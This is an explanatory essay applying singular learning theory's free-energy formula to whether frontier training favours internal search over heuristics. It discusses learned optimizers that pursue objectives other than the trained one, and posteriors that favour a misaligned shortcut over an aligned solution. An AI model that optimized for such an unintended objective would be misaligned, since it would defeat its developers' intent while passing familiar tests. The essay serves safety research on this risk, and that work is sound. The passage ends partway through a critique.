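# Whether free-energy tradeoffs predict general-purpose optimizers at frontier data scales

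## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed it over more than two decades. AI safety researchers took it up more recently because it bears on which internal mechanism a network ends up with when several quite different ones would fit the training data.

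One proposed answer is that the largest training runs should yield general-purpose optimizers. A network could do well on its training data by storing many heuristics, narrow rules that each cover one class of situations, or by learning a single general mechanism, such as an internal search that works out each answer afresh. The heuristics tie up many parameters, each of which has to sit near a particular value. The general mechanism is supposedly more compact, so it leaves more parameters free to vary without harm. This would make it more degenerate, in the theory's terms, and Bayesian learning favours the more degenerate of two solutions that fit equally well. The claim is that the general mechanism should therefore displace the heuristics given enough data.

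No single work seems to set out this whole argument. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the free-energy formula that governs how Bayesian learning weighs one solution against another. The worry about learned optimizers goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The link between these two ideas is looser. johnswentworth (2022), in the LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search*, argued that a policy needing fewer parameters leaves more of them free, so it takes up more volume in parameter space and is easier for training to find. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, came closest to the full question in a comment under that post. Murfet asked whether some general principle of Bayesian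 statistics makes general-purpose search algorithms dominate the posterior, at least for data made of sequences of varying length, but did not offer an answer.

### Loss, posterior and free energy

The loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the data. If a language model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is −log(1/2), or about 0.69 nats. (A nat is the equivalent of a bit for natural logarithms, and every logarithm here is natural unless marked otherwise.) The full list of a network's parameters is w, and L(w) is the network's loss averaged over n data points. For a language model, the data points might be tokens or whole sequences, and the choice matters.

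Ordinary training ends with one setting of w. Bayesian learning keeps all of them and assigns each a probability. It starts from a prior φ(w), which encodes how plausible each setting is before any data arrives, and then multiplies by the probability that the setting gave to the data:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · e^(−nL(w))

The result is the posterior. Because n is in the exponent, even a small difference in loss matters a great deal once there are enough samples. If two settings differ in loss by 0.01 nats per sample, the posterior weight of the better one relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 samples and e^100 after 10,000.

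A single point in a continuous space has zero probability, so the comparison is between regions, each a neighbourhood of some solution. A region's posterior weight, before normalisation, is the integral of φ(w) · e^(−nL(w)) over all the settings in it. The free energy F is minus the log of this weight, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. If two regions differ by 7 nats, the one with lower free energy is about 1,100 times as probable as the other.

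A region can have low free energy because its settings have low loss, or because it contains a great many settings whose loss is nearly as low as the best. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) similarly expresses free energy as the sum of the total training loss expected under the posterior and the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The divergence is larger the more the posterior narrows down the parameters.

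### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

Degeneracy is the extent to which parameters can change without raising the loss. Networks have plenty of it. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, one can scale up the weights into a unit and scale down the weights out of it by the same factor without changing the output. Symmetries like the second are present everywhere in the network, and Murfet, in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, regards them as the boring part. The theory is interesting because different kinds of solution have different amounts and kinds of degeneracy.

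Losses with two parameters are enough to show how to measure it. The first example is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl with its lowest point at the origin. The parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. Making ε a hundred times smaller therefore makes the area a hundred times smaller.

If the loss is w₁² alone, changing w₂ has no effect on it, so the loss surface is a valley whose minima form a line. Within a fixed square, the settings with loss within a tolerance ε of the minimum form a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the strip's area by only nine tenths.

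In both cases the volume of nearly-as-good settings shrinks as a power of the tolerance. The exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. The bowl has λ = 1 and the valley has λ = 1/2. When a loss looks locally like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares, by Murfet's rule. A model with d parameters and no degeneracy therefore has λ = d/2. Textbooks call this classical case regular.

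Real losses need not look like sums of squares, and the general definition covers them too. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ at a local minimum by the way the volume V of settings within ε of that minimum behaves as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 for both the bowl and the valley. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, Lau and colleagues get λ = 1/4, so this loss is more degenerate than the valley even though neither parameter is free everywhere. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) finds λ = 1/2 and m = 2 for w₁²w₂², whose floor is a pair of crossing lines. Counting free directions at a typical point of either floor would give λ = 1/2 and m = 1, which is the wrong λ for the first loss and the wrong m for the second. Handling such losses in general requires algebraic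 geometry.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) also describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when halving an already small error. That number is one in the bowl and one half in the valley. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the unusual sense that its weights can be set less precisely. λ depends on the data distribution as well as on the network, so the same weights can have a different λ under different data.

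Researchers can't compute λ from its definition for a large network, so they estimate it. They sample parameters near a trained solution from a softened version of the posterior and measure how much the loss rises on average. If the rise is small, the solution is degenerate and the estimate is low. Furman and Lau tested this method on deep linear networks, where the true value is known from theory, and found good agreement up to 100 million parameters.

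### The free-energy formula

For a region around a solution with loss L and learning coefficient λ, the free energy after n samples is

F = nL + λ log n + lower-order terms

The first term is the solution's total loss on the data, so it favors accuracy. The second term penalizes complexity. After n samples, the posterior weight of a setting whose loss exceeds the best by ε is multiplied by e^(−nε) relative to the best setting. This factor is close to one when ε is well below 1/n and close to zero when ε is well above it, so the settings that still count are those within about 1/n of the best. By the definition of λ, their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that volume, or λ log n.

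Both examples match this exactly. Summed over the plane, the bowl has a weight of π/n, and a stretch of valley of length 2 has a weight of 2√(π/n). At a million samples these are about 0.0000031 and 0.0035, so the valley has over a thousand times the weight of the bowl when both reach the same lowest loss. The two weights would be equal if the bowl's loss were lower by seven millionths of a nat per sample. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with the logarithm of n, so where losses differ at all, more data increasingly favors the lower loss.

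The lower-order terms are −(m−1) log log n, which slightly lowers the free energy when the multiplicity m is higher, and a random part that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe derives the expansion for independent samples in the limit of large n, under technical conditions on the model. At any actual n, the bounded part could matter. Murfet says in AXRP that the formula suggests switches between solutions but, with the lower-order terms unknown, does not alone guarantee that they will occur in a real system.

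λ also governs prediction. Watanabe shows that the expected loss on a fresh sample exceeds the best achievable by about λ/n, so among solutions of equal loss the more degenerate ones generalise better. "Fresh" here means drawn from the same source as the training data.

*Patterning* (2026) uses the term "internal model selection", which it credits to Watanabe, for the way the posterior favors some equal-loss algorithms over others within one network. The claim about optimizers depends on this principle, which is a result about Bayesian learning. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent selects.

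### Heuristics, search and general-purpose optimizers

Suppose a network has to drive a delivery van from a depot to a customer. The most specialised solution is a memorised list of turns, such as left at the church, second right, then straight on for a mile. A slightly broader rule is to take whichever road at each junction points most nearly at the destination. This rule is a heuristic, because it maps a class of situations directly to an action. It works unless a river blocks the chosen road.

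A route planner instead starts with a map, a starting point and a destination. At each step it lists the junctions it could reach next and scores each one, for example by the distance covered plus the straight-line distance remaining. It extends the most promising route and repeats until a route reaches the destination. This is internal search, a computation that generates options, evaluates them against a criterion and selects among them. Unlike the list of turns, the planner still works when the destination changes. A general-purpose optimizer is a learned mechanism that can apply such search to many goals or problems.

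The planner uses a heuristic, the straight-line distance. Search and heuristics are often combined in practice. johnswentworth expects any efficient general search to rely on heuristics, and argues that these tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so that the same heuristics can serve many goals.

The definitions in the literature do not quite agree. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not show that a system is an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything. johnswentworth defines general-purpose search as taking in a problem or goal from a broad range and returning a plan that solves it, so a mechanism can count as search without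 enumerating whole candidate plans. Oliver Sourbut, a commenter, objected that this definition might even admit inverting a matrix to solve a least-squares problem. *Searching for Search* concludes that nobody yet knows what "search" covers. Anyone who wants to test the claim on a trained network first has to decide what counts as search.

Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect training to produce optimizers. The first is compression. A list of every turn in a long, complicated maze takes more bits to write down than a general maze-solving program. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce the general solver even when the training data contains only one maze.

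The second reason is diversity, and it comes with a toy model. Suppose the environment consists of N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of search for itself at run time, and spread the rest over the N instances as precomputed rules. Each instance then benefits from

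(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in all. One more bit of run-time search adds a full bit to every instance and costs each of them f′(x)/N bits of precomputation, so search pays once N exceeds f′(x). Hubinger and colleagues grant that the model rests on questionable simplifications. It assumes, for instance, that building a searcher costs the same however varied the environment is. They also expected the balance to favour heuristics in many systems of the time, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it.

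The sample size n appears in neither argument. The toy model depends on N, the number of distinct tasks, and the data can grow many times larger without adding a new task. The claim about optimizers at frontier scale tends to conflate n and N.

The difference between mechanisms matters for safety because a list of turns is useless in an unfamiliar town, whereas a planner with the wrong destination still drives there efficiently. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. They name two hazards, which are unintended optimization and optimization toward an objective other than the one the developers trained for.

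Tests on familiar inputs would not reveal the problem, because both mechanisms produce the same behaviour on them. This is one reason *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, argues for evidence about mechanism as well as behaviour. If developers had a sound theoretical reason to expect optimizers past a certain amount of data, they would know when to start looking for them.

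### The size of frontier training runs

Large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had passed a trillion parameters by 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the Pro version, with 49 billion active for each token. The smaller Flash version has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. The figures for the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are second-hand. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists several Kimi K2 models at 1.0 trillion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 58 times the size of a 48-billion-parameter predecessor, which works out to about 2.8 trillion.

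A model's size only loosely predicts its quality. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model performs about as well as V4-Pro while activating far fewer parameters, and attributes this partly to better-curated training data.

*Motif 3* (2026) reports pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the tokenizers its developers compared it with.

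Reasonable round figures for a large run are therefore 10¹² parameters and 1.5×10¹³ tokens. If n is the number of tokens, log n is about 30.3. Doubling the tokens to 3×10¹³ would double the nL term in the free energy but raise log n only to 31.0.

A network of 10¹² parameters with no degeneracy would have λ = 5×10¹¹ and a complexity penalty of about 1.5×10¹³ nats, or one nat for every token in its training data. One nat per token is the entire loss of a model that gives each correct token a probability of 37%, so a penalty of that size would almost certainly matter. Degeneracy reduces the penalty by an amount that depends on the solution.

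As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters, the number in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1.5×10¹³ tokens would therefore take about 4×10²⁴ operations.

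## What the formula says about which solution wins as data grows

Take two regions of one network's parameter space. In the first, the network handles its training data with a general solution G, such as an internal search. In the second, it uses a set of heuristics H. Subtracting G's free energy from H's gives the log of the posterior odds in favour of G:

log odds for G = n(L_H − L_G) + (λ_H − λ_G) log n − C

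L_G and L_H are the losses of the two solutions, and λ_G and λ_H are their learning coefficients. C is a fixed penalty on G relative to H that stands in for the lower-order terms. When the total is positive, the posterior prefers G. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression but assumes that the lower-order terms cancel, which makes C zero. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) keeps them, combining all terms that grow no faster than log log n into one constant per region. C is the difference between two such constants.

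"Costlier" can therefore mean a higher loss, a higher λ or a higher fixed cost, and the three behave very differently as data accumulates. Between a million samples and a trillion, the contribution of a loss gap grows a millionfold, the contribution of a gap in λ doubles, and the fixed cost stays where it was. Four combinations matter for the claim about optimizers:

| Loss of G compared with H | λ of G compared with H | Fixed cost C | Which solution the posterior prefers |
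|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | None | G at every n |
| Higher | Lower | None | G at first, H later |
| Lower | Higher | None | H at first, G later |
| Equal | Lower | Positive | H at first, G later |

In the first row, the general solution is both more accurate and more degenerate, so it has the higher posterior probability from the start and there is no data threshold to look for. The reverse is also possible. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, expect a memorised solution to have both the lower loss and the lower λ when the training data contain only a few tasks. In that case, the general solution never has the higher posterior probability, however much data is added.

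### When accuracy and degeneracy pull in opposite directions

Suppose that G is more degenerate than H but predicts slightly less well. Write δ for the size of the loss gap, in nats per sample, and Δλ for the size of the gap in λ. G is ahead as long as

n / log n < Δλ / δ

and H is ahead afterwards. If δ is 0.001 and Δλ is 100, the right-hand side is 100,000, and n/log n reaches that value at about 1.4 million samples.

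G's lead peaks long before the crossover, at n = Δλ/δ, or 100,000 samples, where it is about 1,050 nats. Beyond that point, each new sample adds more to G's disadvantage from loss than to its advantage from the log n term. By 10 million samples, H is ahead by about 8,400 nats. The odds switch abruptly around the crossover, going from 1,100 to one in favour of G to 1,100 to one against it within about 15,000 samples, or 1% of the data so far.

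A loss gap ten times smaller moves the crossover to about 17 million samples, a little more than a tenfold increase. Making the gap in λ ten times larger has the same effect, because the crossover depends only on the ratio of the two gaps. H still wins with enough data, however small the loss gap is.

If G is the more accurate solution and H the more degenerate one, the same numbers apply with G and H swapped, so H leads up to 1.4 million samples and G leads after that. In this case the general solution takes over as data grows because it predicts better, and H's greater degeneracy only delays this. With equal λ and no fixed penalty, an advantage of 0.001 nats per sample would put G ahead by 7 nats after 7,000 samples.

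Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, call a transition "Type-A" if it goes from a simple, less accurate solution to a complex, more accurate one. Chen and colleagues give an example where theory provides exact values for both loss and λ. Their small network compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. One solution arranges five of the features as the corners of a regular pentagon and drops the sixth, while another arranges all six as a hexagon. The hexagon fixes three more parameters (two weights and a bias), which raises λ from 7 to 8.5. Its squared error is 0.04819, compared with 0.06874 for the pentagon. Log-loss in this model is half the squared error, so the hexagon's loss is lower by about 0.0103 nats per sample (one input vector).

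With those values, the two leading terms give a crossover at about 1,000 samples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed that the main transition the theory predicts occurs.

A variant of the pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, 0.0618. To leading order, its free energy is higher than the hexagon's at every n, so the posterior never concentrates on it. A real network has many more candidates than just G and H, and the region with the lowest free energy takes nearly all the posterior weight. A general solution that beats one set of heuristics could therefore still lose to a better set, or to some mixture of search and heuristics.

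These crossovers are rough estimates because they depend on what counts as a sample. Suppose the gap of 0.001 nats is per token and the data come in sequences of 1,000 tokens. If n counts sequences, the gap is 1 nat per sequence, and with Δλ = 100 the crossover falls at about 650 sequences, or 650,000 tokens. Counting tokens instead gives 1.4 million, more than twice as many. The posterior cannot depend on the unit, so the lower-order terms must make up the difference of 100 × log 1,000, or about 690 nats. A calculation that leaves them out can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

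### When the two solutions are equally accurate

If G and H have the same loss, the first term disappears and the log odds for G come down to Δλ log n − C. G is ahead once

n > exp(C / Δλ)

Without the fixed term, the formula would favor the more degenerate solution over the heuristics at every amount of data. Lee and colleagues call this kind of switch from one solution to another a "Type-B" transition, in which λ falls and the lower-order terms rise. Carroll and colleagues also note that the tradeoff between loss and λ does not account for a drop in complexity without the lower-order terms.

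With C = 100 and Δλ = 5, the crossover comes at about 4.9×10⁸ samples. With C = 100 and Δλ = 10 it comes at about 22,000, and with C = 200 and Δλ = 5 at about 2.4×10¹⁷. The crossover grows exponentially with C/Δλ, so when the ratio is 20, as in the first example, a 10% error in it changes the predicted sample size by a factor of about seven.

The shift to G is also gradual. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), when two solutions are equally good, the odds favouring the one with lower λ grow roughly as the sample size raised to the power Δλ, the gap in λ. With Δλ = 5, doubling the data multiplies the odds for G by 32. Moving from 1,100 to one against G to 1,100 to one in its favour takes about 16 times as much data, an increase from about 120 million samples to 2 billion. In the earlier example, where the solutions differed in loss, the same change in odds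 took 1% more data.

Several things could contribute to C, including the prior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, notes that the prior enters only through constant-order terms, which can matter a good deal when n is low.

How far the degenerate directions extend also matters. Shortening the valley of the loss w₁² to a tenth of its length cuts its weight to a tenth at every n, which raises its free energy by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If G had 43 free directions, each a tenth as long as the corresponding one for H, the shorter lengths would add about 99 nats to G's free energy.

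There may also be many more separate regions that implement some adequate set of heuristics than regions that implement a general mechanism. If so, H as a whole gains an advantage equal to the log of the ratio between the two counts. Differences in the multiplicity m matter little, because their contribution grows with log log n, which rises by only 1.2 between ten thousand samples and ten trillion.

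*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a bound on code length in which λ multiplies log n and a constant covers a written description of an entire family of models together with its prior. G and H are parameter settings of the same network, so they share that description, and its length cancels when one free energy is subtracted from the other. The bound therefore doesn't support reading C as the extra length of the program that G implements, which would make a C of 100 nats equal to 144 bits of extra description. Nobody seems to have measured C for a search mechanism in a trained network, and without a value for it we can't predict at what amount of data the crossover occurs.

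The equality of loss also has to be nearly exact. Suppose G is slightly worse, by δ nats per sample. Its log odds are then Δλ log n − C − δn, which reach their maximum at n = Δλ/δ. The maximum is positive only if

δ < Δλ · exp(−1 − C/Δλ)

For C = 100 and Δλ = 5, G never wins if its disadvantage is more than about four billionths of a nat per sample. For Δλ = 10, the limit is 0.00017 nats. Even a small advantage can make G win much sooner. With Δλ = 5, an advantage of a millionth of a nat per sample lets G take over at about 17 million samples instead of 490 million.

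Equal average loss isn't enough either, because the free-energy formula uses the loss on the particular samples drawn. If G and H assign different probabilities to individual samples, the gap between their total losses drifts randomly by an amount that grows with the square root of n. Suppose their losses on a single sample typically differ by 0.01 nats, with each equally likely to have the lower loss. After 4.9×10⁸ samples, their total losses would typically differ by about 220 nats. G's advantage from degeneracy is only 100 nats by then, so which solution is ahead would depend on chance.

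Troiani and Murfet set out the condition in Watanabe's theorem that excludes this situation. The condition, called relatively finite variance, implies that all the best parameters make the same predictions on the data. In the equal-loss case, the two mechanisms therefore give practically the same output probabilities throughout the training distribution and differ only in how they compute them or in what they do on other inputs.

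### Which case the claim about optimizers needs

The claim is usually worded so that G takes over because of degeneracy. That explanation requires the equal-loss case, in which G has the same loss as the heuristics, a lower λ, and some fixed penalty that lets the heuristics win at first.

If G is less accurate than the heuristics, the formula gives the opposite result. Degeneracy helps the general solution when data are scarce, but this advantage disappears as data grow. This could realistically happen wherever the training tasks form a finite list, because knowing the list can improve accuracy and a general method doesn't use that knowledge. For example, Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems where the best possible predictor for any finite set of tasks is one that has memorised them.

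If G is more accurate but less degenerate, it does eventually take over. This would support a much more ordinary idea, that more data favours whatever predicts better, which one can expect without learning coefficients. Someone who saw only the change in behaviour might mistake it for support for the claim.

In a mixed case, G has lower loss and lower λ but also a fixed penalty C. Both of the terms that grow with n then favour G. With C = 100, Δλ = 5 and a loss advantage of 0.001 nats per sample, G takes over at about 46,000 samples, where the loss term contributes 46 nats and the degeneracy term 54. As n grows further, the loss term accounts for nearly all of G's lead.

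Measuring loss and λ could distinguish these possibilities. If λ rises and loss falls when a network switches from heuristics to a general mechanism, accuracy drove the change. If λ falls while the loss on the training distribution stays level, degeneracy is the better explanation. If both fall, finding out which mattered more requires comparing n times the drop in loss with log n times the drop in λ.

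### How researchers have used the formula

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) gives the clearest theoretical treatment of the equal-loss case. It places Turing machines, the standard formal model of a computer program, inside a continuous space of "noisy" programs, in which each instruction has some chance of being misread. Every ordinary program is a point in this space with its own λ. Two programs that answer correctly on all the inputs in question have the same loss on every dataset, so they cannot differ in fit by chance, and λ determines which one is favored as data grows. Murfet and Troiani show that two algorithms can compute the same function and still differ in their local geometry, which must be true for the claim about optimizers to hold.

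They add two qualifications. First, a program that gives some wrong answers but fits well on average and has a small λ may dominate a correct program at small to moderate n. The correct program has to win only in the limit. Second, they expect the lower-order terms to matter significantly when the thing to be learned is a program, and they treat λ as a starting point for the theory. This leaves C largely unstudied, although it is the most relevant quantity because it determines the crossover between equally accurate solutions.

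Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the tradeoff between loss and λ to AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. They generously assume that developers have specified the behaviour they want perfectly, in something like a constitution thousands of pages long, so that only the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss. Representing all the rules, edge cases and moral distinctions accurately may take a complex solution with a high λ. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs would have a somewhat higher loss and a lower λ. The posterior then puts more weight on the simple, misaligned solution until n/log n exceeds Δλ/δ.

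As a made-up example, suppose each sample is one training dialogue, and the shortcut goes wrong on one dialogue in 10,000, where its loss is 5 nats higher than the aligned solution's. The average loss gap is then 0.0005 nats. If the aligned solution's λ is higher by 1,000, the crossover comes at about 35 million dialogues. The posterior would put more weight on the shortcut until the data contained about 3,500 clear counterexamples to it.

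To apply this to real training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that gradient descent's preference at a given training step resembles the posterior's at some sample size, which increases with the number of steps. If so, training may favour the misaligned solution for a while and could end before the switch. They also point out that developers often prune or quantise a finished model to make it cheaper to run. Both methods tend to trade some accuracy for lower complexity, which would make the problem worse.

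They describe the theory's contribution here as a proof of concept, which seems right. The mathematics shows that a perfect specification does not guarantee the intended solution at finite n, but it doesn't establish that the intended solution loses in practice, because nobody has estimated Δλ and δ for aligned and misaligned behaviour in a language model. It is a plausible guess that aligned behaviour has the higher λ, based on how complicated human values are.

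The alignment argument also fits poorly with the claim about optimizers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the simple solution as a heuristic strategy that uses fewer effective parameters than one that has internalized the intended objective, but the claim about optimizers requires the heuristics to be the complex solution. More data also has the opposite effect. In the alignment argument, enough data eventually shifts the posterior to what the developers specified, whereas in the claim about optimizers, more data produces the worrying mechanism. The formula is compatible with both accounts because it does not determine which solution has the lower λ.

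## Whether internal search would be more degenerate than a set of heuristics

The claim about optimizers requires search to have a lower λ than the heuristics it replaces. The usual reason for expecting this is that search reuses the same information for many decisions. In a town with 1,000 junctions, a table showing which way a delivery van should turn for every position and destination has about a million entries. A map of the town might have 2,000 roads, and a route planner can work out every entry in the table from it. The table should therefore have a much higher λ than the map and the planner together. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same intuition about memorised and general solutions.

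### A simple additive model

Suppose the training data contain T tasks and the network has a separate heuristic for each, with no shared parameters. The loss is then a sum of terms that each depend on different parameters, so the posterior weight is a product of one factor per heuristic. The free energies therefore add, and so do the λs. If each heuristic has λ = λ_h, the total is Tλ_h.

A search module has a λ of its own, λ_s, however many tasks it serves. It also needs a little extra for each task, λ_t, for example to recognise the goal. Search has the lower total when λ_s + Tλ_t < Tλ_h, which means

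T > λ_s / (λ_h − λ_t)

With made-up values of λ_s = 2,000, λ_h = 5 and λ_t = 1, the break-even point is 500 tasks. At 1,000 tasks, the heuristics have a λ of 5,000 and search has a λ of 3,000. If recognising a task takes as many constrained parameters as solving it with a heuristic, search never becomes simpler than the heuristics.

The sample size n does not appear in this condition, so more data on the same tasks cannot make search the simpler solution. But n does affect when the posterior favors the simpler solution. Only samples from a heuristic's own task constrain it. If the tasks are equally common, there are n/T such samples, so each heuristic adds about λ_h log(n/T) to the free energy rather than λ_h log n. Every sample constrains the shared search module, so it adds the full λ_s log n. This difference gives search a fixed penalty of T(λ_h − λ_t) log T, which is part of the constant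 C.

If the losses are equal and nothing else contributes to C, the crossover comes at

n = T^(a/(a−1))

where a is T divided by the break-even number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, twice the break-even number, search takes over at a million samples. With 750 tasks it takes over at about 420 million. With 550 tasks it would need about 10³⁰, far more than any training set contains. Being slightly simpler is therefore not much use to search, even in a model built to favour it.

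A real network also needs a way to choose which heuristic to apply. Murfet and Troiani analyse a program that classifies its input and then runs one of two separate routines. An error in one routine cannot affect inputs handled by the other, so the second derivatives of the loss that couple the two routines are zero. The classifier can still interact with both routines, so strict additivity would require it to be fixed. λ can also depend on higher derivatives.

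### What search needs besides the search

The million-entry table is a weak comparison for the planner. A rule of heading towards the destination at every junction is a stronger one, since it needs only the positions of the junctions. The planner also needs the road connections between them and has to store several partial routes, so it is more complex than the rule. Unlike the rule, it still works when a river is in the way, but this makes it more accurate, not more degenerate.

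A searcher needs a model of what its actions lead to and an evaluator to score the results. A network that predicts its environment well might already contain a usable model, so the searcher may not need a separate one. But the heuristics could also use that model, which would lower λ_h.

A searcher is also likely to keep many of its heuristics, since it uses them to choose which options to consider first. If it keeps a fraction r of the original heuristics, the break-even point rises to λ_s / ((1 − r)λ_h − λ_t). In the example above, keeping half of them raises it from 500 tasks to about 1,330, and if the searcher keeps four fifths, search is never simpler.

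Depth is also a problem for internal search. A computer program contains the code for a loop once and runs it as often as necessary, but a standard transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. To run ten steps of search within one pass, the network would have to learn the search step about ten times. If each copy has a λ of 200, ten steps have a combined λ of 2,000 and twenty have 4,000, which doubles the break-even number of tasks. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid this by spreading the steps over many tokens, since it reuses all its weights for each token.

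Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, made a similar distinction in an early sketch, *Proof idea*, where he expected λ in networks without recurrence to be related to the size of a circuit rather than the length of a program. Bushnaq has since said that the sketch contains many mistakes, but the argument from layers doesn't depend on it. A search program is short because it reuses the same steps, whereas a circuit without recurrence needs a separate copy of those steps for each repetition.

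### Redundant heuristics

The additive model also overestimates λ for heuristics that overlap. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet shows that an error-tolerant part of a program can have a lower λ than its length suggests. In the same space of noisy programs, let w be the probability that the computer misreads a given symbol each time it reads it. If one misreading spoils the output, the loss grows as w², and the symbol contributes 1/2 to λ. If it takes two misreadings, the probability of failure is about w² and the loss grows as w⁴, so the symbol contributes only 1/4.

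Murfet and Troiani derive a bound from this. Suppose a program still gives the right answers after any k errors from a chosen set of d possible kinds. If only those kinds of error can occur, λ is at most d/(2(k + 1)). Tolerating one error halves the bound. The restriction matters because nothing can correct an error in the last step, and the correcting mechanism can itself go wrong. The bound therefore does not show that adding error correction lowers the λ of the whole program.

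When researchers disable one component of a trained network, others sometimes compensate. This looks like error correction and is known as self-repair. Murfet conjectured in an online comment that if two settings of the weights compute the same thing and only one has self-repair, that one will have the lower free energy. The reasoning is that self-repair makes behaviour robust to small changes in the weights, which implies a low local learning coefficient. Murfet called this "just intuition" and said it should be possible to check empirically, but that nobody had done so.

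The noisy-program result may not carry over to networks. The computer in that result has a new chance of reading a symbol correctly each time, whereas a network uses the same altered weight throughout, so it needs a separate backup component. Let u be the error in the main component and v the error in the backup, and suppose the output gets worse only if both are wrong. The loss is then u²v², which has the same λ of 1/2 as a single component with no backup. If the network needed both components, λ would be 1, as for the bowl-shaped loss.

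In this toy case, the second component adds nothing to λ because of self-repair, but the first component's contribution doesn't shrink. Self-repair also raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2. If u and v each range from −1 to 1, this gives the version with a backup about eight times the posterior weight of the version without one at a million samples. That supports the direction of Murfet's conjecture, although the advantage comes from a lower-order term. A network with 1,000 heuristics that back each other up in pairs could have about the same λ as one with 500 separate heuristics, so counting heuristics overstates their complexity.

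Error tolerance might also favour search. *Simple versus Short* speculates that a reinforcement learning policy that takes effective control of its environment could correct errors as it runs, which would allow the policy to be simpler and might link Bayesian simplicity to goal-directedness. For example, a planner that replans at each junction can recover from a wrong turn, unlike a memorised list of turns. But the simple heuristic of heading towards the destination also recovers, unless the wrong turn leaves an obstacle such as a river on the direct route.

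### Whether a low λ means a short program

Much of the intuition in favour of search comes from how short search algorithms are when people write them down. Their shortness is evidence for search only if short programs have a low λ and long ones do not.

Murfet and Troiani work out the connection for noisy programs. For each possible error in a program's code and each input, they count the ways of making that error once during a run that would change the output. The curvature of the loss in the direction of that error depends on the average square of this count. If two errors tend to change the output on the same inputs, their effects are correlated, and the program may constrain them less than it would two unrelated errors.

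The worked example is a program of six rules that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its code has 30 possible errors. When the program runs for two steps on six short strings, 24 of these errors are harmless if they occur once. Correlations among the other six leave only four directions in which the loss curves, so the program's length is a poor guide to the geometry of its loss.

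According to Murfet, λ is in a certain sense a lower bound on program length for noisy Turing machines. A short program must therefore have a low λ, but a long one may too. A long, redundant collection of heuristics could be just as degenerate as a short search program, so the bound gives only limited support to the case for search. Murfet also expects λ to be at most a lower bound in neural networks.

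Even for Turing machines, the geometry depends on the machine that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani point out that one could build a universal machine with a lookup table that skips part of a particular program. The internal structure of the skipped part would have no effect on λ. For a neural network, the architecture plays the role of the machine, and some architectures may give search a high λ.

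Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, presses this point in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse argues that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise, because nothing in it connects a low λ with a simple function. The counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. As the discussion under the post makes clear, it has the form

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

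Skalse claims that, given the single data point (1, 1), x⁴ has the lowest λ, since one can vary many parameters around it without changing the function. The model would then favor x⁴ over the constant function f(x) = 1, which is simpler and seems the natural guess.

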